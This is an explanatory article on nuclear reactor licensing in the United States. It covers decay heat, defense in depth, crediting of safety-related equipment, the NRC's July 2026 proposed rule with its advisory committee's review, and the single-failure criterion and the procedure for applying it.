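# Deterministic defense in depth and the single-failure criterion in nuclear reactor licensing

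## Reactor accidents, layers of protection and the meaning of credit

Before a company may build or run a nuclear power reactor, it must convince a government regulator that the plant will protect the public even when parts of it break. In the United States that regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the work from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975. Much of its review relies on defense in depth, the practice of arranging successive layers of protection so that if one fails, the next still protects the public. The single-failure criterion, part of this practice, requires the applicant to assume one further failure in addition to the accident itself and show that the reactor stays safe. The test is deterministic, meaning that the regulator specifies the accident and the failures by rule and checks the outcome against a limit, without considering how probable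 the accident and failures are.

### Why a reactor can melt after it shuts down

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium nuclei in a chain reaction. Control rods can stop the reaction within seconds by absorbing the neutrons that carry it from one nucleus to the next. But the rods do not stop the radioactive decay of the fission products, the fragments of split nuclei that remain in the fuel. This decay continues to release heat, called decay heat, for weeks and months.

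The rule of thumb in Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* is 7% of the earlier power immediately after shutdown, about 2% within an hour and 1% within a day. The nuclear engineer Nick Touran gives similar figures: Touran (2011) puts the start at 6–7% and the level after a day below 1%. A formula that engineers usually name after the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner allows a closer estimate:

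$$\frac{P(t)}{P_0} = 0.066\left[t^{-0.2} - (t+T)^{-0.2}\right]$$

Here $P_0$ is the power before shutdown, $t$ is the time since shutdown and $T$ is the time the reactor had been running, both in seconds. For a large plant with a core that produces 3,000 MW of heat (about 1,000 MW of electricity) and has run for 500 days, $T$ is 43.2 million seconds and the second term in the brackets stays close to 0.030.

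| Time since shutdown | $t^{-0.2}$ | Share of full power | Decay heat, formula | Decay heat, rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.000 | 6.4% | 192 MW | 210 MW |
| 1 hour | 0.194 | 1.1% | 33 MW | 60 MW |
| 1 day | 0.103 | 0.5% | 14.5 MW | 30 MW |

The two estimates nearly agree at the start and differ by a factor of two after a day. A licensing calculation would instead use a standard curve fitted to measurements. Even on the lower estimate, the heat released over the first day equals about nine and a half minutes of operation at full power. That is enough to boil away about 750 tonnes of water already at boiling point, more than the whole cooling circuit of such a plant holds. The training text *Calculation Of Decay Heat* explains that unless pumps replace the water or carry the heat elsewhere, the core temperature rises until the fuel melts. Fuel melted this way at Three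 Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, hours or days after the chain reaction had stopped.

In any accident, a plant must therefore be able to stop the chain reaction, cool the fuel and contain the radioactive material. Regulators call these the safety functions. Four physical barriers contain the material. The ceramic fuel pellets hold most of the fission products in place, and sealed metal tubes, the cladding, surround the pellets. The steel vessel and pipes of the cooling circuit enclose the fuel, and a containment building encloses the circuit. *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that writes nuclear safety standards, treats the safety functions as the means of keeping these barriers intact. A plant that loses cooling can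 lose its barriers one after another. Overheated cladding splits, the pellets melt, molten fuel can burn through the vessel, and hydrogen from the reaction of hot metal with steam can explode and break open a building.

### The five levels of defense in depth

The IAEA's levels of defense in depth include control systems, procedures and the people who would evacuate a town, as well as physical barriers. Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, engineers at the French utility EDF, write in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (2017) that the concept entered nuclear safety in the 1960s and early 1970s and grew to five levels as it came to cover severe accidents and the response outside the plant. The examples below are from a pressurized-water reactor, the most common type, which keeps its cooling water under enough pressure to prevent boiling.

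| Level | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and equipment failures | Conservative design of the reactor vessel, and regular inspection of its welds for cracks |
| 2 | Detect and correct abnormal operation before it becomes an accident | Automatic water sprays that bring coolant pressure back down when it drifts too high |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the plant must withstand by design | Emergency pumps that inject water after a pipe breaks |
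| 4 | Limit a severe accident, in which fuel melts, and protect the containment | Catalytic plates that combine hydrogen with oxygen before it can explode |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a release | Evacuation of people near the plant |

The levels come into play in order as an accident worsens. An undetected crack in a pipe is a failure at level 1. If it leaks, operators can notice the falling water level, top up the circuit and shut down in an orderly way, which is level 2. If the pipe breaks, the emergency pumps of level 3 have to keep the fuel under water, and the single-failure criterion mainly applies here. Level 5 can begin before a release. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, cites the IAEA's recommendation that reactors above 1,000 MW of heat have a zone 3 to 5 km in size where authorities act based on conditions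 at the plant before any significant release.

The five levels of defense in depth give five chances to prevent an accident or limit its consequences only if they can fail separately, so the IAEA asks designers to keep them independent as far as practicable.

American usage is looser. The NRC's glossary entry, *Defense-in-depth*, describes multiple independent and redundant layers, such that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon", but gives no fixed number of layers. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) covers six decades of the agency's documents and concludes that the term was not defined consistently but was used in whatever way best suited each document. The term is too vague to serve as a design requirement for a pump, so designers have to meet narrower rules about which equipment must exist and what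 the analysis may assume about it.

### What a license review decides, and what credit means

The NRC grants a license when it finds reasonable assurance that the plant will adequately protect public health and safety. The traditional route requires a construction permit and then an operating license; a newer route combines the two. Either way, the applicant submits a safety analysis report that describes the design and presents calculations of what would happen in each of a set of accidents. Reviewers check the calculations and, at least as carefully, the assumptions behind them. Assumptions about which equipment works usually affect the results most.

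In licensing language, to "credit" a system or an action is to assume in the safety analysis that it will do its job. The regulator can refuse credit even for equipment that everyone expects to work. For example, a pressurized-water plant's main feedwater pumps run every day, and operators would gladly keep using them to remove decay heat after a shutdown. The analysis may still give them no credit and assume they don't run, because they depend on the electricity grid and their owner did not buy, test and protect them to the strictest standard. A smaller emergency pump that has spent years on standby does receive credit, because the applicant has shown that it meets the requirements for equipment the analysis relies on.

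The analyst does not scale credit by reliability, so a pump that starts 19 times in 20 is not entered at 95% of its flow. The analysis assumes that a credited pump delivers at least its specified flow, unless it is the component assumed to fail under the single-failure criterion, and that an uncredited pump delivers nothing. Applicants can also seek credit for operator actions or a reactor's physical behavior. In a letter on its planned framework for advanced reactors, NRC (2024) proposed to credit the slower response of some designs to accidents and their smaller, slower release of fission products.

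Refusing credit makes the plant weaker in the analysis than it really is. Defenders of the practice see the difference as a reserve against mistakes in the analysis, while critics object to the cost. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said the July 2026 proposal would "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", as quoted in POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

### One accident, analyzed two ways

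Suppose a pipe in the cooling circuit breaks. A deterministic analyst takes the break as given, assumes that grid power and one emergency pump or generator are also lost, and calculates how hot the cladding gets. Under the traditional US rule, the cladding must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). The plant passes or fails regardless of how often such breaks happen. A probabilistic analyst starts from how often pipes break, estimates how likely the grid, generators and pumps are to fail at that moment, and multiplies the break frequency by the failure probabilities in each sequence of events. To use invented round numbers, if a pipe broke once in 1,000 reactor-years and emergency cooling failed completely in one of every 1,000 breaks, this sequence would damage the core once in a million reactor-years. The sum of the frequencies of all such sequences is the plant's core damage frequency.

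The probabilistic method can distinguish likely accidents from unlikely ones, which the deterministic test cannot do. But it counts only the accident sequences on its list, so an accident that nobody thought of adds nothing to the total. The NRC's *Framework for Development of a Risk-Informed, Performance-Based Alternative* (2006), a working draft without the standing of a staff position, treats incompleteness as a kind of uncertainty, alongside uncertain data and uncertain models, and relies on deterministic defense-in-depth principles to deal with all three. The right balance between the two methods has long been disputed. The Commission had already raised the question with its advisers when the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999) looked for pitfalls in combining them. The 2026 proposal keeps both. It would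 let plant owners use core damage frequency to show that a modification needs no prior approval, but POWER quotes the NRC as stating that this would not "replace or supplant the deterministic licensing basis".

### Redundancy, diversity and independence

Redundancy and diversity are two of the three properties that determine whether spare equipment is worth having. Redundancy means having more equipment than the task needs. Drouin and colleagues point out that a ship with four reasonably reliable engines is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one engine, however much care goes into that engine. Diversity means performing the same function by different means. If some of the ship's engines run on steam from a nuclear reactor and others on diesel, a flaw in one type cannot stop them all.

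A ship's engines are independent if they share nothing through which one failure or event could disable several of them. If each engine has a 1 in 100 chance of failing on a crossing, four independent engines would all fail once in 100 million crossings. But if all four are diesels that draw on one tank, and the fuel in that tank is contaminated once in 1,000 crossings, the ship loses all power about once in 1,000 crossings. A fifth engine on the same tank would barely change that. Using different engine types would help against bad diesel, but not against a flood in an engine room that they share.

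The emergency feedwater system of a pressurized-water reactor has the same three properties. Two electric pumps provide redundancy, since either can supply enough water to remove the decay heat. A third pump provides diversity because it runs on steam produced by the decay heat, so it can work when the plant has lost alternating current. Separate rooms, power supplies and cable routes provide independence. At Fukushima Daiichi the emergency generators were redundant, but one tsunami flooded most of them or the switchgear they fed.

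### From distance to machinery

The NRC's *Defense in Depth*, a history page for students, traces the phrase "defense in depth" to the trench systems of the French and German armies in the First World War. The Atomic Energy Commission applied the idea to reactors in WASH-740, its 1957 study of the possible effects of a major reactor accident. The study states that even if a run of failures destroyed the core, the public would face no hazard "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached".

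At that time, reactor safety relied on distance for much of the defense. In 1950 the Commission's Reactor Safeguard Committee had proposed a rule of thumb that the area kept clear around a reactor should have a radius, in miles, of 0.01 times the square root of its heat output in kilowatts. For a 3,000 MW core this gives about 17 miles, a circle of more than 900 square miles. Utilities wanted larger reactors close to their customers, and in 1962 Consolidated Edison applied to build one in Queens, New York City. That plant never got its permit, but over the 1960s the Commission increasingly accepted engineered safeguards, such as containment buildings, sprays, filters and emergency cooling, in place of distance.

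Pumps and valves took over part of the protection that distance had provided. Unlike distance, they can lose power or fail to start, so the Commission needed rules for how they might fail, and it put many of these rules into the General Design Criteria. Its staff first described the criteria as guidance to applicants in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Proposed Amendment to 10 CFR 50*. The Commission adopted them in 1971 as Appendix A to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the part that governs reactor licensing. The criteria are numbered requirements for quality, fire protection, the fission product barriers, cooling systems and containment. The appendix opens with definitions, including that of a single failure.

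The General Design Criteria gain legal force through the construction permit application. The Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* says that an applicant must state the plant's principal design criteria and show how the design relates to them. The General Design Criteria are the minimum content of that statement for familiar types of water-cooled reactor and serve as guidance for other types. In 1992 the NRC decided not to apply them to operating reactors whose construction permits predate May 21, 1971.

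Applicants have had to request an exemption to depart from a binding criterion. The July 2026 proposal would instead let them justify the departure within the license application. It would also loosen Criterion 28, which now prescribes analysis of accidents in which a control rod shoots or drops out of the core and power surges. Applicants could propose a different accident suited to their design. According to POWER, Nieh aimed for the Commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In October 2026 the agency finalized its first major reactor rule under the executive order behind the proposal, but that rule concerns test data from government demonstration reactors, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. The change to the criteria was then still a proposal.

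## Choosing the accidents and the equipment that may be counted on

A safety analysis can only show that a plant survives the accidents it includes, so a review starts with the list of accidents. The applicant then determines which equipment must work in those accidents, and that equipment is legally classified as safety-related. If an accident is removed from the list, a pump needed only for that accident can lose this classification and the testing and earthquake protection that come with it, which makes the pump much cheaper.

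### Listing the events

For large American water-cooled reactors, the list of events comes from Chapter 15 of the Standard Review Plan, the manual NRC staff use to review applications. Chapter 15 groups events by their effect on the plant: too much or too little heat removed from the cooling circuit, slower coolant flow, a power surge, a gain or loss of water in the circuit, or a release of radioactive material from a tank or other subsystem. Within each group, the applicant looks for the worst case. If a pump trip and a closed valve both reduce cooling, and the closed valve heats the fuel more, a full calculation for the valve covers the pump too.

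Chapter 15 also separates events by how often they are expected. Anticipated operational occurrences, such as a turbine trip or the loss of the electricity grid, are disturbances expected at least once in a plant's life. Postulated accidents, such as a break in the largest coolant pipe, are not expected at any given plant, but the design must withstand them. The limits are stricter for the more frequent events. In an anticipated occurrence, the cladding must remain intact, the pressure must stay within 110% of its design value, and the event must not grow into an accident without another, unrelated fault. In a postulated accident, some fuel may fail, provided that pumps can still cool it and the dose outside the plant stays within its limit.

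In NRC's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026), the transcript of a July meeting, NRC project manager Jacqueline Tulip described the list as qualitative, based on judgment and experience with large light-water reactors (those cooled by ordinary water). It may therefore not fit newer designs. For example, a reactor cooled by molten salt at low pressure has no high-pressure pipe to burst, and it may have accidents that Chapter 15 leaves out.

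### The three-part test

The test for safety-related equipment stands in section 50.2 of Title 10. A structure, system or component belongs to the class if the plant relies on it to keep working during and after design-basis events so as to assure any one of these:

- the integrity of the reactor coolant pressure boundary, meaning the vessel and pipes that hold the pressurized coolant;
- the ability to shut the reactor down and keep it safely shut down;
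- the ability to prevent or limit accidents that could expose people off site to doses comparable to the regulatory guideline values.

An emergency injection pump clearly qualifies as safety-related, and so does everything it needs to run: the diesel generator that powers it, the generator's fuel tank, the cables, the cooling water for the bearings and the sensors that send the start signal. The safety-related class includes only equipment that the safety analysis relies on, so where two systems could each do a job, the applicant may credit one and leave the other outside the class.

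The test depends on the term "design basis events", which section 50.2 does not define. The NRC acknowledged in its July 2026 proposal that the rule on electrical equipment defines the term, but that this definition does not explicitly carry over and reviewers have relied on the Chapter 15 list instead. The part of the test about the pressure boundary is also written for water-cooled reactors. In an early draft of Part 53, a newer licensing framework for reactors of any type, NRC staff replaced that part for other designs with the capability to perform other safety functions, such as the cooling that keeps required barriers intact.

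### What the label costs and buys

Safety-related equipment must have a documented history. Appendix B to Part 50, which the Atomic Energy Commission added in 1970, requires a quality assurance program covering design, fabrication, construction and testing. A buyer should be able to trace a bolt to its batch of steel. A factory without such a program can still supply a part, but the buyer then has to inspect and test it against a written list of its important characteristics. According to complaints that the NRC summarizes, many suppliers outside the nuclear industry do not know Appendix B. The appendix also does not explicitly address software.

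The equipment must also work in the conditions in which the plant would need it. It has to keep working through the strongest earthquake assumed in the plant's design. A manufacturer may test a sample cabinet of relays on a shaking table, while engineers calculate the stresses in items too big to shake. Electrical equipment that could be exposed to steam after a pipe break needs environmental qualification, in which a laboratory typically ages a sample with heat and radiation until it resembles a part at the end of its service life. The laboratory then exposes the sample to the temperature, pressure, moisture and radiation of the accident.

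Once the plant is running, the equipment credited in the analysis is subject to technical specifications, which are operating limits attached to the license. Operators typically start each emergency diesel generator once a month to test it. If one of two emergency cooling trains (each a complete set of equipment able to do the job) is out of service, they typically have 72 hours to restore it before they must begin shutting down the plant. At an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000 MW plant loses nearly a million dollars in revenue each day it is shut down, so its owner has a strong reason to keep spare parts in stock.

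In return, the owner gets credit for the equipment in the accident analysis. Some calculations allow credit only for safety-related equipment. For example, an applicant estimating the dose from a large release of fission products into the containment may count only on safety-related features to reduce it.

### Reliable equipment that gets no credit

A good operating record is not enough for equipment to be credited in the accident analysis. The main feedwater pumps run all year, but thousands of hours of normal service are little evidence that a pump would run after an earthquake or in a room full of steam, and no operating limit requires the owner to keep it available in case of an accident. There are exceptions. For example, since the 1970s NRC staff have accepted ordinary turbine valves as a backup for closing off steam when a steam pipe breaks and a safety-related isolation valve fails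 to shut.

The analyst must also assume that ordinary equipment works when its operation would make an accident worse. If a main steam pipe breaks, the escaping steam cools the reactor far too quickly. In a pressurized-water reactor, colder water slows neutrons more effectively, so the chain reaction can restart. Main feedwater pumps that kept running would feed the break and make the cooling worse. The analysis therefore assumes they keep running until safety-related valves cut off the flow, although it would not count on the same pumps to remove decay heat.

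Some requirements cover equipment outside the safety-related class for the same reason. The rule on environmental qualification applies to ordinary electrical equipment if its failure in accident conditions could stop safety-related equipment from doing its job. An unclassified crane or pipe above an emergency pump needs supports strong enough to keep it from falling on the pump in an earthquake. In 1979 the NRC warned owners that steam from a broken pipe could make unqualified control systems move valves the wrong way. That same year, coolant drained through a stuck relief valve outside the safety-related class at Three Mile Island.

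### Grades between safety-related and ordinary

The three-part test sorts equipment into only two groups, although equipment varies by degree in its importance to safety. IAEA guidance uses three safety classes. Designers rank each function by how bad the consequences would be if it failed, how often the plant is likely to need it, and how soon. The equipment then takes the class of its function. Rapid shutdown after a serious accident belongs in Class 1. Class 2 can include cooling that the plant needs only later, or a backup to a Class 1 function. Class 3 includes much of the equipment for severe accidents, some of which would have no special requirements under a strict yes-or-no scheme.

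American regulators have added equipment grades piecemeal. An optional 2004 rule lets owners further divide safety-related and ordinary equipment by its contribution to risk, so that a safety-related valve that contributes little can receive lighter treatment. Passive plants needed a different approach, because designs such as Westinghouse's AP1000 cool the reactor after an accident by gravity, natural circulation and stored pressure, which lets the designer leave the active pumps and diesel generators out of the safety-related class. The passive systems can work for about 72 hours without operators or alternating current, after which the water tanks need refilling.

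The NRC applies its "regulatory treatment of non-safety systems" to these plants. The treatment covers non-safety equipment that the plant needs after the first 72 hours, in earthquakes, for accidents named in other rules, or to meet the Commission's goals for risk and containment performance. It also covers equipment needed to keep active systems from interfering with passive ones. The NRC sets reliability targets and suitable oversight for this equipment but does not impose the full safety-related requirements. Class 3 in the IAEA scheme has a similar purpose, but the IAEA starts from function and grades all equipment, whereas the NRC starts with the safety-related class and then adds requirements for important equipment outside it.

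### Thresholds in the July 2026 proposal

Among other changes, the NRC's July 2026 proposal would add the missing definition of a design-basis event to section 50.2, along with a definition of beyond-design-basis events. Both would be based on the frequency of the initiating event, the fault that sets off an accident. The proposal stems from an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025, which asked the NRC for "determinate and data-backed thresholds" to focus assessments on credible risks.

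The numbers are in a draft guide, DG-1454. *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a July 24 letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the NRC's chairman, describes the bands and the analysis for each.

| Category | Initiating events per reactor-year | Analysis | Equipment that may get credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design-basis | $10^{-4}$ or more | Conservative Chapter 15 methods | Safety-related |
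| Beyond-design-basis | At least $10^{-6}$ but below $10^{-4}$, or an event that another regulation requires applicants to consider | Realistic conditions and best-estimate methods, with key uncertainties evaluated | Also ordinary equipment, unless the initiating event affects it |
| Non-credible | Below $10^{-6}$ | None, unless another regulation requires it | None needed |

In the middle band, the applicant could count on the ordinary feedwater pumps if the event left them running. The applicant would still have to show adequate defense in depth and sufficient margins, and address cliff edges, where slightly worse conditions lead to a much worse outcome.

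The frequency to compare with the threshold is the upper 95% confidence bound, so uncertainty pushes an event toward stricter treatment. An event with a best estimate of $3\times10^{-5}$ and an upper bound of $2\times10^{-4}$ would be a design-basis event. For an event that has never happened in $N$ reactor-years of operation, the bound is

$$\lambda_{95} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

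The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. If an event has never occurred in that time, the upper bound on its frequency is about $1.5\times10^{-4}$ per reactor-year, which is too high to move it out of the design-basis band. Reaching the lower threshold on such a record alone would take 3 million reactor-years. Applicants can get further with data on individual parts, since every plant has thousands of welds and valves, but they will depend on models for the rarest events.

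An event can also be classed as design-basis for reasons other than its frequency. Tulip told the committee that the draft guide counts as design-basis any single operator control input or control-system failure that could upset the plant and lead to an undesirable state. An applicant would therefore not have to argue about how often an operator makes the wrong input.

For existing plants, the effect on the list would be modest and would go in both directions. Kevin Coyne of the NRC staff compared the thresholds with operating records and expected control-rod ejection to drop to a lower category. The loss of a safety-related electrical bus, the switchboard that feeds a train, happens about once in 1,000 reactor-years and would be added to the list. Coyne said this addition could be hard for an operating plant to deal with and easier for one that relies on passive equipment. Owners of current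 plants may choose whether to adopt the definitions, but Tulip said the staff intend those who do to adopt the whole approach, including any events it adds. The definitions would bind applications submitted 180 days or more after a final rule took effect.

Some events must be considered however rare they are. The largest pipe breaks have their own rule. Applicants must also still analyze a substantial release of fission products, which tests the containment, as well as station blackout (the loss of all alternating current) and anticipated transients without scram, in which the control rods fail to shut the reactor down after a disturbance. The NRC first considered putting the last two in the design-basis category but decided against it because experience had shown that lighter treatment was adequate. Committee member Robert Martin worried that risk numbers might turn these deterministic requirements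 into a checkbox exercise. Tulip answered that the proposal removes none of them, though an analysis showing that an event is infrequent could support a request for an exemption.

### Counting initiating events instead of sequences

The staff chose the frequency of initiating events because operating records supply much of the data, and because estimating the frequency of whole accident sequences usually requires a full risk assessment, which Part 50 does not demand. The drawback is that a rare sequence can be classed as design-basis. Suppose that after the bus that fails once in 1,000 reactor-years is lost, an independent backup fails one time in 100. The sequence has a frequency of $10^{-5}$ per reactor-year, but DG-1454 would make it design-basis because the initiating event's frequency of $10^{-3}$ decides the category.

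Under the Licensing Modernization Project, an industry method that the NRC endorsed in 2020 for reactors not cooled by light water, the same sequence would be beyond-design-basis. Part 53, as reproduced in the Lexaris collection of legal texts, also defines design-basis accidents as event sequences. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned of confusion between these uses and noted that "design basis accident" would remain undefined in Part 50 alongside the new term "design basis event".

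In limited cases, the draft guide lets an applicant combine an initiating event and one independent failure of an ordinary system into a single event. If a disturbance happens once in 100 years and the system fails once in 1,000 demands, the combination has a frequency of $10^{-5}$ per year and would appear to fall below the design-basis range. The applicant would in effect have taken credit for equipment that is not safety-related. The guide limits such combinations, and the committee asked the staff to explain the purpose of those limits more clearly.

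The committee called the overall approach "viable" but suggested adding limits on consequences within each band, as the industry method does, because equally rare events can release very different amounts of radioactive material. More fundamentally, it objected to the statement in DG-1454 that compliance with Part 50 inherently provides adequate defense in depth. The committee accepted this for the large water-cooled reactors for which the NRC's predecessor wrote the rules, but found it far from evident for designs with new coolants, passive systems and little operating history. It wanted a separate assessment for those designs.

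The order's call for determinate thresholds is also in some tension with placing the numbers in guidance rather than in the rule. Guidance is not binding, so an applicant may propose other thresholds with a justification and needs no exemption. Coyne described this as very flexible for applicants, but it also means reviewers could end up debating the threshold itself for an unusual design.

### Departing from a General Design Criterion

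To get an exemption from a regulation today, an applicant must first fit the request into one of six "special circumstances", such as undue hardship. John Hughey of the NRC staff told the committee that reviewers sometimes have no doubt about the engineering but still struggle to match the request to a circumstance. Under proposed sections 50.220 and 52.220, an owner or applicant could instead propose an alternative to an acceptance criterion on its technical merits. The justification would have to draw on a risk assessment, show that defense in depth and safety margins remain, and go through a panel of people who know the plant.

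Hughey argued that an alternative would be easier to request than an exemption but harder to get approved. An exemption must pose no undue risk to the public, whereas an alternative must provide the same level of safety as the criterion it replaces. If an owner stops maintaining an obsolete system because other equipment covers its function, the plant may be less safe than before without posing undue risk. The change could then qualify for an exemption but not as an alternative. Gregory Halnon, the committee's chairman, questioned whether the two standards differ when no number is involved, and Hughey agreed that both require judgment.

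A new sentence in the introduction to Appendix A would likewise remove the need for exemptions from the General Design Criteria. Several of these criteria contain the single-failure criterion, so a designer could argue that another arrangement is as safe for a particular system, without waiting for the NRC to consider proposals to replace the single-failure criterion everywhere. Committee member Walter Kirchner said he had seen applications invoke "functional containment", a set of barriers in place of a conventional containment building, with no technical evidence that it would work for the design. Hughey replied that this was why the proposed rule lists what a justification must contain. The committee supported the approach in its letter.

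### Sorting plants by their dose without safeguards

The proposal would also change how the NRC judges a site. Any stationary power reactor whose owner applied after January 10, 1997 now has to meet the same siting rules regardless of size. Under the proposal, the rules would depend on the unmitigated dose. This is the radiation dose at the edge of the area the owner controls if the safeguards fail. Plants below 25 rem, about 80 times what an average American receives from natural sources in a year, would be Tier 1 and follow more flexible rules. Plants above 25 rem, or with an undetermined dose, would be Tier 2.

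Conventional accident analysis already uses 25 rem as a limit at that boundary, but it allows the applicant to count safety-related equipment. In this analysis, the analyst assumes that an extreme event such as an earthquake has caused widespread failure, and may count only the inherent physical and chemical properties of the radioactive material and the highest temperature it would reach without cooling. The result also depends on the distance to the boundary, so the same small reactor could be Tier 1 on a large site and Tier 2 on a small one.

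A companion draft guide, DG-4036, sorts plants into five siting categories by unmitigated dose and links these to earthquake design categories. Equipment whose failure would do more harm has to withstand rarer earthquakes. A designer would thus know how strong the safeguards need to be before doing any detailed seismic analysis.

The committee thought this a worthy objective. The method has worked well at Department of Energy facilities other than reactors, but the committee doubted that it would suit the full range of commercial reactors without more guidance. In some microreactors, a power surge without shutdown could be far worse than a loss of cooling. Tracy Radel of the NRC staff had said at the July meeting that the analysis would include only surges that an external hazard could cause, for instance by compacting the core in an earthquake. The committee asked for clearer guidance on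 whether and how to include other surges. Such a calculation deliberately assumes unrealistic conditions and can produce large doses. The committee expected that people who have heard that small reactors are safe might misread these doses.

### Lighter quality assurance and self-approved changes

For safety-related equipment, a new Appendix T would offer an alternative to Appendix B, built on international quality standards and graded by importance to safety. It would be open only to copies of an earlier plant that keep the same safety equipment, and it might end NRC oversight of some suppliers. Kirchner objected to talk of extending it to first-of-a-kind plants. He argued that this would dilute quality because Appendix T is a standard for the supplier's process, whereas Appendix B is a standard for the product. The full committee found the draft adequate for repeat plants and suggested considering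 it for first-of-a-kind plants too. It also found the draft inconsistent about equipment that falls between the two classes, including the ordinary systems that passive plants depend on.

Under the plan to let owners use core damage frequency to approve their own modifications, a change must add less than $5\times10^{-7}$ per reactor-year to core damage frequency and less than $5\times10^{-8}$ to the frequency of a large early release. The plant's totals must stay below $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-5}$, respectively. Owners would also have to document that defense in depth and margins remain, but the committee found little guidance on how to determine this. NRC reviewers now check that judgment before a change goes ahead, and the committee recommended that early audits concentrate on it.

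### The committee's verdict and the state of the rule

The committee supported the rulemaking "at a high level". It welcomed the removal of outdated requirements and noted that applicants must still show adequate defense in depth and sufficient margins. It was concerned that making such broad changes so quickly could leave contradictions between rules, and that dropping prescriptive requirements could open new vulnerabilities. The NRC estimates that the whole package would save a net $1.86 billion before discounting.

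Much of the proposal replaces fixed requirements with reviewers' judgment, so it matters who the reviewers are. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell said in a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people. The White House budget for fiscal 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts.

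The NRC appears not to have finalized the July proposal by late November 2026. By then it had completed other rules under the same executive order, one in October on data from government demonstration reactors and one on November 3 on contested licensing hearings. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) covers the hearings rule. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the NRC published another rule on November 17 that would confine the committee to the reviews that the law requires and end its power to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The rule will take effect on February 1, 2027 unless significant objections arrive by December 17. The committee's legal duties include advising on proposed safety standards.

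## Assuming the worst single failure

After listing the accidents and its safety-related equipment, the applicant must show that each accident ends safely with as much of that equipment out of action as the single-failure criterion requires. It traces the consequences of each possible failure through the plant and bases the analysis on the most harmful one.

### The definition, clause by clause

The General Design Criteria, in Appendix A to Part 50 (eCFR, *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*), define a single failure as any occurrence that leaves a component unable to do its safety job. Examples are a pump that does not start, a valve that sticks or a circuit breaker that opens. A pump that runs but delivers less water than the analysis requires also counts as a failure. The definition sets no minimum likelihood, so the analyst must consider the failure of even a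 very reliable generator.

Several failures that result from one occurrence count as one. For example, an emergency diesel generator needs battery power for its controls and for the breakers that connect it to the pumps. If the battery fails after the grid is lost, the generator does not start, and the injection pump, containment spray pump and cooling-water pump on that train do not run. Counting all of these as one failure makes the criterion much more demanding than a rule about losing one component, because the damage depends on how the designer connected the equipment. If the same battery also powered a valve in the other train, one failure would affect both trains.

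The definition then divides components into active and passive. Active components, such as pumps, valves and relays, have to move or change state to do their job, while passive ones, such as pipes and tanks, do not. A system must survive the failure of any one active component with all the passive ones working, and the failure of any one passive component with all the active ones working, so designers don't have to assume a failed pump together with an unrelated leaking pipe. It remains unsettled whether cooling systems must withstand passive failures at all. The introduction to Appendix A, which the Atomic Energy Commission adopted 55 years ago, still lists the question among matters that need further development.

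The definition applies the test to the system's safety function, not to individual trains. A system can pass with an entire train out of action if the remaining equipment can perform that function.

### The criteria that apply it

Seven of the General Design Criteria require a system to work despite a single failure.

| Criterion | System | Function that must survive |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Onsite electric power, including batteries | Supply the safety equipment |
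| 21 | Protection system: the sensors and logic that detect trouble | Shut the reactor down and start emergency equipment |
| 34 | Residual heat removal | Remove decay heat after shutdown |
| 35 | Emergency core cooling | Cool the fuel after a loss of coolant |
| 38 | Containment heat removal | Bring down pressure and temperature in the containment |
| 41 | Containment atmosphere cleanup | Control fission products and hydrogen in the containment |
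| 44 | Cooling water | Carry heat from equipment to a river, the sea or the air |

Criterion 17 applies the single-failure test only to the plant's own power supply. The connection to the grid needs two physically independent circuits, but both may run through the same switchyard, so one fire there could cut the plant off from the grid. Criterion 21 is stricter than the others because it normally requires the protection system to keep its minimum redundancy even while a channel is out of service. A common arrangement has four channels and shuts the reactor down when any two send a trip signal, so it still works with one channel under test and another failed.

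Criterion 33, on the system that replaces water lost through small leaks, does not mention a single failure. Criterion 35 limits the effect of this omission because it covers loss-of-coolant accidents, which the appendix defines as leaks too large for that system to keep up with. For most pipes that pass through the containment wall, Criteria 55 and 56 prescribe the hardware directly. The standard arrangement is one isolation valve inside the wall and one outside, so that if one sticks open the other can still close the line.

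### The procedure

The analysis of an event goes through seven steps:

1. Fix the event, such as a break of a given size at a given place.
2. Remove whatever the event itself disables. A broken pipe can spill emergency water, flood a room or whip into a neighboring cable.
3. Remove the electricity grid where the rules require it.
4. Remove every component that could have failed earlier without anyone being able to tell.
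5. Fail one of the remaining components, along with everything that depends on it, and work out the result.
6. Restore that component, fail the next, and keep the worst result.
7. Compare the worst result with the limit.

Equipment lost in steps 2 to 4 does not count as the single failure. It is gone before the analyst chooses one.

The procedure can be written compactly. Let $S$ be the credited equipment, $C(e)$ the equipment that event $e$ disables, $L(p)$ the equipment without electricity in power case $p$, $U$ the equipment with undetectable failures, and $D(f)$ the equipment lost through failure $f$ and its consequences. The equipment left working is

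$$W(e,p,f) = S \setminus \big[\,C(e)\cup L(p)\cup U\cup D(f)\,\big]$$

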